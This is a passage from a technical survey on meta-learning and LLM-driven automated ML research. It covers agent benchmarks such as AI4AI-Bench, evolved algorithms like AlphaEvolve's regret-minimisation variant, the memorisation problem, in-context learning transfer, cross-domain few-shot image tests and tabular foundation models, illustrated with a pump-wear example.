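TPE ranked last of the seven methods tested with Opus 5. Some of the measures favour agents by design, because changing preset numbers can't remove most of the memory a model needs for each request. But reducing training time is closer to an ordinary tuning problem, and all six agent systems with Opus 5 cut the time needed to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to under 300, while TPE needed 510. This shows that freedom to rewrite the program can be very valuable when the language model is strong enough to use it. It doesn't overturn the earlier result for a fixed list of hyperparameters, since none of these agents was limited to TPE's options.

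More elaborate agent systems did not reliably do better than the simple one, which ranked second with both language models. A system that coordinates several agents ranked first with Opus 5 but fell well behind the simple system with GPT-6 Astra, where it used an average of only about 30 of its 100 experiments.

### Do agents design architectures or tune numbers?

Some of the agents' changes in *Auto-Research Arena* went well beyond tuning and altered the architecture itself. To reduce the number of weights, agents applied the same transformer block several times instead of using a separate block for each layer. They also gave each repetition its own learned scaling factor. Human researchers were already working on similar designs, so these changes don't establish that the agents invented something new.

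Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, run by Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro over 27 days. Li grouped the experiments by architecture and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between groups. For example, if one architecture scores 58 and 62 with different hyperparameters and another scores 88 and 92, the choice of architecture accounts for 98% of the variation. In Li's data, it accounted for 94%, and Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

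The 94% figure is weak support for that conclusion. It depends on how much the options differ, so a list with one very good option and several poor ones will give a high percentage whoever does the searching. On a second collision dataset, 31 randomly chosen configurations gave 75% without any agent. The 94% also fell to 50% when Li used equal numbers of experiments from each group. Most of the effect came from choosing among six pretrained networks for processing video frames. Among experiments that used the best of these, the choice of the next part of the architecture explained only 3.5%. The agents proposed combining three of the pretrained networks, an option outside the original search space, but the best such combination ranked tenth.

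Software bugs affected about 8,975 of the experiments. For example, the program ignored the agents' choice of loss, and people had to find the problem. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best average precision in one place and scores above 0.98 in another, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' code changes directly. They gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A program then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test the agent could not use. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, although perfection is sometimes impossible. A language model, for example, would have to predict every word with certainty.

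The average score across 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than 40% of the attempts scored below the original algorithm. Success depended heavily on the project. On removing weights from a language model, 27 of 29 attempts beat the original, but on fine-tuning a model to write code, only 2 did.

Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only the run's settings, such as its length or hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, update rule, training signal or data. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference may partly reflect the strength of the systems. Allowing more reasoning raised the share of changes to how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

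Some of the most successful changes replaced the original method. One project used reinforcement learning to train a language model to solve Sokoban puzzles, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which led to a perfect score. This design works very well for Sokoban, but it would not help on a task where no program can already find the best move.

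### Do the designs work on other tasks?

Each search in the last three sections looked for a design for a single task. Ferreira and colleagues report the best of hundreds of validation scores, and those scores also guided the search. Chi and colleagues hide the final test from the agent, which makes it harder to overfit, but they still test on the task the agent worked on. Chen and colleagues went slightly further. They gave the ideas from their ten-minute runs to a new search and trained the resulting model for an hour. It scored 0.9112 on held-out text (lower is better), compared with 0.9295 for the original program. The ideas were therefore compatible with longer training, although some of the improvement may come from the new search.

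Programs that evolve algorithms as code can be tested more thoroughly, because the finished algorithm can run on new tasks unchanged. DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a loss for training language models on human preferences. It is unrelated to DiscoRL. In the search, a language model wrote candidate losses as code, a program trained a model with each one, and the language model used the scores to propose the next candidate. The best loss blends two familiar formulas and also worked on tasks the search had not used.

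AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind in 2025, keeps a population of programs. It picks a good one, has a language model modify it, scores the result and adds it to the population. Many of its early uses did not need held-out tasks. For example, if it finds a faster way to multiply two matrices, anyone can check the answer directly. A learning algorithm does need held-out tasks, because its value depends on how it performs on new problems.

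In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a standard method for games with hidden information, such as poker. The method plays against itself and records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. Its final answer is an average of the strategies it used. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the method adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies.

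The search used four small games, and the researchers tested the resulting algorithm on 14 others. They measured exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to their best response. The evolved algorithm had lower exploitability than existing methods on 15 of the 18 games. The researchers then removed parts of it to see which mattered. The table gives the typical exploitability of each reduced version, with the full algorithm set to 1.

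| Change | Four search games | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adjustment for fluctuating regrets | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Remove the boost to new regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Remove the 500-round delay before averaging | 180,000 | 101 |
| Keep only three core parts | 6.3 | 0.76 |

The first two parts helped a lot on the games used for the search but much less on other games. This is meta-overfitting, and it occurred in code that people can read. The three core parts are the delay, a rule that makes negative regrets fade almost immediately, and a prediction of the next regrets. With only these three, the algorithm did worse than the full version on the search games but about a quarter better on the others.

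This is good evidence that an evolved algorithm can transfer, at least to similar games. But the test games include larger versions of the ones used in the search, and the results come from a single evolutionary run. The researchers also used results from the 14 games to decide what to remove, so those games are not a fully independent test of the simplified version. The delay is exactly half of the 1,000 rounds after which the search scored every algorithm, so a different length might need a different delay.

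Li and colleagues recommend using language models to propose combinations of ideas, testing which parts help on new tasks, and leaving the final simplification to a person. The pump engineer could similarly let an agent work on its code with records from some stations, remove its additions one at a time to see which ones help at other stations, and reserve a few more stations for a final test.

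## How well does learned design transfer to tasks with a different structure?

Reserving a few stations for a final test shows how well a design works at stations like the old ones. But the water company may later buy a station unlike any of them. Its photographs may come from an infrared camera. Different sensors may give its table more columns or columns of a different type. Its records may list twelve kinds of damage instead of five. Or the data may look the same but the relation between inputs and labels may differ. For example, a vibration level that meant heavy wear at the old stations may mean light wear at the new one.

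*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) defines a task by its possible inputs, its possible labels, the probability of each combination of the two, and the loss. Any of these can differ between tasks, but most meta-learning research keeps the kind of input, the set of labels and the loss the same. A different number of columns or classes is easy to notice because many networks can't accept the new data. A change in how labels depend on inputs is more dangerous, since the network still runs and its wrong answers look like its correct ones. The learned designs in earlier sections had mixed success with unfamiliar tasks. DiscoRL's rule worked in games outside its discovery set, whereas VeLO fell behind on very large models.

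### When does a learned rule do harm?

The one-weight pump model is simple enough to calculate the harm exactly. Its learned rule starts from the family's mean $\mu$ and moves one third of the way towards the average of two gauge readings. Suppose the true wear at a new station is $\mu+\delta$. On average, the estimate stops short by two thirds of $\delta$, which contributes $4\delta^2/9$ to the expected squared error. The gauge's noise contributes another 2/9, so the total is

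$$\frac{4\delta^{2}+2}{9}$$

The plain average of the two readings has an error of 2 at every station.

| Distance from the family's mean, $\delta$ | Learned rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.33 | 2 |

The two methods have equal error at $\delta=2$. In the original family, where wear has a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of stations lie within 2 of the mean, and the learned rule is better for these. At a station with $\delta=4$, however, its error is more than three times that of the plain average.

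The engineer can get some warning from the readings. Within the family, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.73 around $\mu$, so the engineer could distrust the rule whenever the average is more than 3.46 from $\mu$. This check would catch a station with $\delta=4$ about two times in three and raise a false alarm at one in twenty ordinary stations.

A change in the gauges is harder to spot. Suppose the new station has the usual kind of pumps but much better gauges, with a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 4. None of the readings would look unusual, but the learned rule would still give them a weight of only one third. Its error would be 0.45, nine times the plain average's error of 0.05.

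More data reduces the harm. With 20 of the original gauge's readings and the same regularisation strength, the rule's estimate moves five sixths of the way to the average. At $\delta=4$ its error is then 0.58, against 0.20 for the plain average. With 200 readings the two errors are nearly equal. So a mismatched design does the most harm when the new task has few examples, which is also when a well-matched design helps most.

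### How many tasks are enough?

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter worked out how much experience guarantees good performance on new tasks from the same family. In his model, the learner sees $m$ examples of each of $n$ tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. It uses these examples to choose a hypothesis space, the set of models it will consider for every later task. A good hypothesis space contains an accurate model for most tasks but is small enough to search with few examples.

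One of his cases is a network that computes $k$ features from the input, using $W$ weights that all tasks share. Each task then adds its own simple combination of the features. With the required accuracy and confidence held fixed, and leaving out constant factors, it is enough to have

$$n\gtrsim W,\qquad m\gtrsim k+\frac{W}{n}$$

The second formula divides the examples needed to learn the features among the tasks. If $W$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 10, a single task needs examples in proportion to 10,010. With 100 tasks, each needs examples in proportion to 110, and with 10,000 tasks, in proportion to 11. Once the network has learned the features, a new task needs examples only in proportion to $k$, which is 10.

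These are upper bounds, so fewer tasks may be enough. Requiring about as many tasks as shared weights is far stricter than practice suggests, since image networks with millions of weights have learned useful features from 64 classes of photographs. The guarantee also applies only to the average error across tasks, so if the best models in the chosen space have an average error of 2%, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 20% or more. It covers only new tasks from the same distribution, so the engineer can't rely on it for a station of a different kind.

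Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, showed what a network can gain from structure shared across tasks. Each task has two classes, whose examples form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on two opposite points, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each at a distance $R$ from zero. The centres differ from task to task but always lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, a flat slice of the full space. For instance, a pump may have 1,000 sensor readings, while the difference between healthy and failing pumps is always some mixture of the same 10 patterns.

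A simplified transformer predicts the class of a new input $x$ from the sign of

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\right)^{T}\mathbf{W}x$$

where the $M$ labelled examples have labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1. Multiplying each example by its label moves both clouds to the same place, so the average in brackets is an estimate of $\mu$. Meta-training sets the matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which should keep the $k$ shared directions and discard the noise in the rest.

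Magen and Vardi proved that after enough training tasks, this network needs roughly $k/R^4$ examples of a new task, while any learner that sees only the new task needs at least about $d/R^4$. In the pump example, that is a hundredfold reduction. No learner could do much better, because even one that knows the subspace in advance needs about $k/R^4$.

The saving requires the new task's centres to lie in the same subspace. If they lie outside it, a matrix that keeps only the shared directions removes all the signal. The network would then do no better than guessing, however many examples it received, while a learner that started from scratch would eventually succeed.

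### Memorising tasks instead of learning to adapt

A network can also fail on new tasks because it never learned to use the support set. Suppose the company wants a network to estimate wear from photographs of gauges, and every station's gauge has its own calibration. The support set contains a few labelled photographs from the station, enough to work out the calibration. But if the background of each photograph reveals which station it comes from, the network can memorise the calibration of every old station and ignore the support set. Its error will then be very low throughout meta-training, but it will fail at new stations.

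Yin, Tucker and colleagues call this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). In complete memorisation, the support set has no effect on the prediction for a given query input. The problem can arise whenever one fixed model could solve all the training tasks. It is an unusual form of meta-overfitting because the network may still predict well for new photographs from the old stations.

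Standard few-shot image tests avoid the problem by shuffling the labels from task to task, so a model can work out the right answer only from the support set. Yin and colleagues instead gave each Omniglot character a fixed label from 1 to 20. With one example per class, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. MAML had scored 95.8% in its original tests, which used shuffled labels.

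*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) points out that shuffling does not help when the answers are numerical. It can also be impossible for other kinds of tasks. In a medical example from Yin and colleagues, each patient is a task and the system must suggest a prescription, so nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random.

The remedy discourages memorising by adding random noise, during training, to the weights that don't change during adaptation, and penalising the network for reducing that noise. Storing 50 calibrations precisely in those weights takes a lot of information and would bring a large penalty, so the network does better by reading the calibration from the support set. This raised MAML's accuracy on the unshuffled Omniglot tasks to 83.3%.

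They also tried a problem much like the one with the gauges. A network had to estimate how far an object on a table was turned from its standard position, which differs from object to object. After meta-training on 50 objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39 on 15 new ones, and the penalty reduced it to 2.26. In a similar test with another meta-learning method, ordinary weight decay lowered the error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the penalty lowered it to 2.89.

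Networks that memorised the objects had a lower training error than those that learned to adapt, so a low training error doesn't show that a network has learned to adapt. A better check is to measure accuracy on the training tasks before any adaptation. If it is already high, the network probably isn't using the support sets. The engineer could also swap in a support set from a different station and see whether the predictions change.

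### How varied must the training tasks be?

Even a network that uses its support set may do so only for tasks like those it trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied the training tasks must be to overcome this limit. In each task, the answer is a weighted sum of ten inputs. The ten weights form a vector of length 1, so each task corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. A transformer sees up to 50 examples from a task and predicts the answer for a new input.

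The researchers trained 12 transformers on different ranges of directions. Each range contained every direction within some angle of a fixed central one, from 15° to 180° (all directions). They then tested each transformer on tasks from the whole sphere.

When the training range was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the range and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, although their training had never included the opposite side. When the answers contained random noise, the threshold was about 135°.

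In ten dimensions, most directions are close to a right angle from any given one, so a range of 120° includes about 94% of all directions, and 135° includes more than 99%. The transformers did extrapolate a long way, since the nearest training task was 60° from the opposite point, but they became fully general only when their training covered all but a small part of the possible tasks. Partial transfer began much earlier, at about 45°.

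With only a few examples, however, the transformers trained on narrower ranges predicted more accurately inside their range than least squares, the standard method for such problems. The pump model has the same trade-off, since its learned rule does better near $\mu$ and worse far away.

In a further 480 training runs, Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048. The transformers generalised to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and varied. Those trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the same range, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled only that range.

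*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of transfer with a formula. Its tasks are also weighted sums, but of 20 inputs. In half of the training tasks, the weights are a mixture of five basic patterns, and in the other half they are a mixture of five others. No training task combines patterns from both groups.

For a simplified one-layer transformer with a very long list of examples, they proved that the error on such combined tasks falls to $\sigma^2$, the unavoidable noise in the answers. The network can therefore solve tasks that had no chance of appearing in training, as long as they are built from familiar patterns. If a task's weights tilt away from the familiar patterns by an angle $\theta$, the error is

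$$q\sin^{2}\theta+\sigma^{2}$$

where $q$ is the number of familiar patterns, here 10. Leaving out the noise, the error is 2.5 at an angle of 30° and 10 at 90°. A model that always answered zero would also have an error of 10, so at 90° the network has learned nothing useful about the task. Further examples don't help. The researchers found the same behaviour in a small version of GPT-2, a full transformer.

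Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning generalises beyond its training distribution only when the new tasks are combinations of the old ones. Goddard and colleagues' experiments show that this isn't always enough. Directions within 15° of a central one can be combined to give any direction, yet a transformer trained on them failed on directions on the opposite side. One difference is that the training tasks in Kwon and colleagues' 2026 study included every set of weights and its exact opposite equally often, while a narrow range of directions excludes the opposites. Without them, a full transformer can learn a narrower rule.

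### From photographs to X-rays

With real images, researchers test transfer by training on one kind of image and testing on others. In a common test from around 2020, they train on MiniImagenet's photographs and test on four other collections. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion* (2020) lists these from most to least similar to the photographs: diseased crop leaves, satellite images, close-ups of skin lesions and chest X-rays.

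In early results, accuracy fell steeply from crop images to chest X-rays. With 50 labelled images of each of five classes, *SB-MTL* (2020) reports 99.85% accuracy for crops, 98.37% for satellite images, 78.41% for skin and 43.04% for chest X-rays. Guessing would give 20%. The previous best results were about 65% for skin and about 37% for chest X-rays.

Features learned from photographs needed adjusting even for image collections close to those photographs. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020), a meta-trained network that kept its features fixed scored 86.57% on satellite images and 52.32% on skin images, with 20 images per class. The full method, which uses an outer loop to prepare the network for fine-tuning, reached 95.01% and 62.72%. This preparation gave slightly better results than ordinary fine-tuning on collections close to the training photographs and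 slightly worse results on distant ones.

Other studies disagree about whether meta-learning is an advantage here. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) cites an earlier finding that ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning did better than meta-learning when the kind of image changed, but its own version of meta-learning consistently beat fine-tuning. In *Meta-Album* (2023), fine-tuning beat MAML and matching networks. Prototypical networks generally beat fine-tuning, except on new kinds of image with one example per class, where fine-tuning was slightly ahead. Accuracy was lower on new kinds of image than on familiar ones, but not dramatically.

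Meta-Dataset, a larger benchmark from the same period, also varies the number of classes and of examples from task to task. *Dynamic Distillation Network for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Recognition with Unlabeled Data* (2021) notes that it consists mostly of natural images, so it tests distant transfer less severely. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, used nine of its datasets and added eight more, including the four collections above. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared three ways of using them:

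- Compare each new image with the class averages, leaving the network unchanged.
- Insert small trainable parts, called adapters, into the network and train them on the support set.
- Leave the network unchanged and train a new classifier, the MIV-head, on its outputs. The classifier gives more weight to the most relevant support images and parts of images.

These are the accuracies, in percent, for one of the pretrained networks:

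| Test images | Class averages | Adapters | MIV-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Meta-Dataset collections, average | 62.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Crop disease | 80.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Satellite | 83.8 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Skin lesions | 35.6 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

Other pretrained networks raised the best results for skin to 48.0% and for chest X-rays to 28.2%. These tasks usually had six or seven classes, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. They are therefore harder than the five-class tests of 2020, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the pattern is the same. Training on the support set adds about ten percentage points for crops and satellite images and very little for chest X-rays, even though the chest tasks averaged 47 labelled images per class.

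None of the three methods has an outer loop over few-shot tasks. They get their features from ordinary pretraining and adapt through ordinary training on the new task. So competitive results on images unlike the training photographs still don't require meta-learning in the narrow sense, at least when the new task has dozens of images per class.

### A learner trained on images and tested on text

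Woerner and colleagues designed a meta-learner, TAIL, to handle changes in input type and number of classes. A separate pretrained encoder first turns each image, text or recording into a list of numbers. A transformer then predicts the queries' labels by in-context learning.

Randomizing each training task keeps the transformer from relying on details that won't carry over to new tasks. For every training task, the program shuffles the encoder's numbers into a new order, so the transformer can't learn that, say, the seventh number stands for fur. It also draws the class labels at random from a large set of learned codes. A task with five classes uses only five codes, but every code gets some training over many tasks, so a later task can have far more classes than any training task.

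They trained TAIL only on images and compared it with a linear classifier and with class averages, using the same encoders for all three. These are the accuracies, in percent, with five examples per class:

| Test | Linear classifier | Class averages | TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 95.17 | 95.26 | 98.51 |
| Blood cells | 68.39 | 69.81 | 84.96 |
| Paintings | 66.21 | 66.06 | 63.03 |
| Chest X-rays | 25.10 | 25.04 | 23.68 |
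| Film reviews, positive or negative | 89.33 | 88.92 | 89.62 |
| Music genres | 38.02 | 54.74 | 55.33 |

TAIL works on text and sound without retraining. GPICL, an earlier transformer that can also accept other types of input, did no better than guessing on music and barely better on reviews. But on both tests TAIL is less than one percentage point more accurate than using class averages, so most of its accuracy there comes from encoders that already separate the classes well. Its meta-training clearly helps only on images. For example, it adds 15 points on blood cells, but on chest X-rays TAIL's accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing.

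A test with a different encoder gives better evidence that the learned rule itself transfers. After meta-training, Woerner and colleagues replaced the large image encoder with a much weaker one. With one example per class, TAIL averaged 53.32% on unfamiliar kinds of image, compared with 46.49% for using class averages, a larger lead than with the original encoder.

When trained on tasks with at most five classes, TAIL could still handle tasks with 100. It was the most accurate method up to about 70 classes, beyond which the linear classifier and class averages were more accurate. A version trained on tasks with up to 50 classes was the most accurate across the whole range.

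### From handwritten digits to house prices

In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single table of handwritten digits, in which each row is an image and the columns hold pixel brightness. The network could predict Californian house prices well by in-context learning. When trained instead on a single table about colleges, it performed almost as well as a random forest on two large collections of test datasets.

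One table can provide many tasks. At each training step, the program picks a column at random as the target and some of the others as inputs. A table with 4 columns allows 28 tasks, and one with 10 columns allows 5,110. Adding rows gives more examples of each task but no new tasks.

The researchers trained 88 networks, each on a different table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. The number of columns in the training table was by far the best predictor of success, while the number of rows hardly mattered. They got the same result when they cut down the college table. A network trained on it after about 70% of the columns were removed did no better than a linear model, but one trained after more than 70% of the rows were removed still performed close to a random forest.

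They then kept the whole table and limited only the number of distinct tasks. The networks were barely better than guessing with five tasks but did well with tens of thousands. This test is more convincing than the comparison between tables because nothing else changed.

Tables from the same field as the test data were no better for training than tables from other fields, and a table that worked well for one test dataset usually worked well for most of the test datasets. In a larger experiment with 1,732 training tables, keeping only those with at least 30 columns reduced accuracy. Narrow tables make poor training sets on their own, but they add kinds of task that the wide ones lack.

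### Retrieval or Bayesian inference?

These results are hard to explain with the Bayesian account of tabular foundation models, in which a network averages over the processes that could have produced its training tables. If that account were right, a network trained only on digits should treat every table as pixel data and predict house prices poorly.

Shaheen and colleagues propose that the network instead learns to retrieve. It finds the labelled rows most similar to the new one and combines their labels, much as a nearest-neighbour method does. Such a procedure works for pixels and houses alike. They offer three kinds of evidence:

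- They gave each of the 88 networks queries that were exact copies of labelled rows. The networks that were better at recovering the copied labels were also better at ordinary prediction, with a correlation of 0.89.
- They changed the transformer so that its attention had to work like a measure of similarity between rows. With three poor training tables, this raised the ROC AUC by an average of 0.109. With good tables, or the large collection, it made almost no difference.
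- Good networks trained on different tables paid attention to similar rows, while poor ones had less in common.

The correlation is the weakest of these, because a better network is likely to be better at most things. The change to the attention is stronger evidence, since it shows that comparing rows by similarity is enough for good predictions, but it doesn't prove that an unmodified network works this way. At test time, the program also selected similar rows to put in the network's input, so ordinary code may have done some of the retrieval. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved, and that their findings may not extend to networks trained only on synthetic tables, such as TabPFN-3.

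The Bayesian argument also holds only for an ideal network on tables from its own generator, so transfer from digits to houses doesn't contradict it. The transformers trained on a limited range of directions show how real networks can differ from the ideal. The ideal Bayesian rule for such a range gives zero probability to any direction outside it. Many of the transformers did better than this rule on tasks from the opposite side, so they can't have been following it exactly. Inside a narrow range, though, they exploited the limits on direction, as a Bayesian method would.

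Both descriptions can be true of the same network. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method, yet its prediction is a weighted sum of the known labels, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. A network that retrieves similar rows may therefore be doing approximate Bayesian inference under the very broad assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

The digit, house, film review and music genre tasks all fit that assumption, given a suitable measure of similarity. They differ in subject and format, but their inputs relate to their labels in the same general way. Chest X-rays seem to fit it poorly, because two images that look alike to a network trained on photographs may show different diseases. One leading tabular network did badly on Neuralk-AI's odd-or-even test, which breaks the assumption altogether. Changing any one of the test's eight yes-or-no columns reverses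 the answer, so a row's closest neighbours all have the opposite label.

Grouped data can break the assumption less obviously, because similar rows from different groups may have different labels. Pretrained networks trailed on such data in BeyondArena. If high vibration means heavy wear at the old stations and light wear at the new one, the old records will mislead a network that relies on similar rows. The engineer should then label some pumps at the new station and compare the results of using all the records as input with those of using only the new station's.
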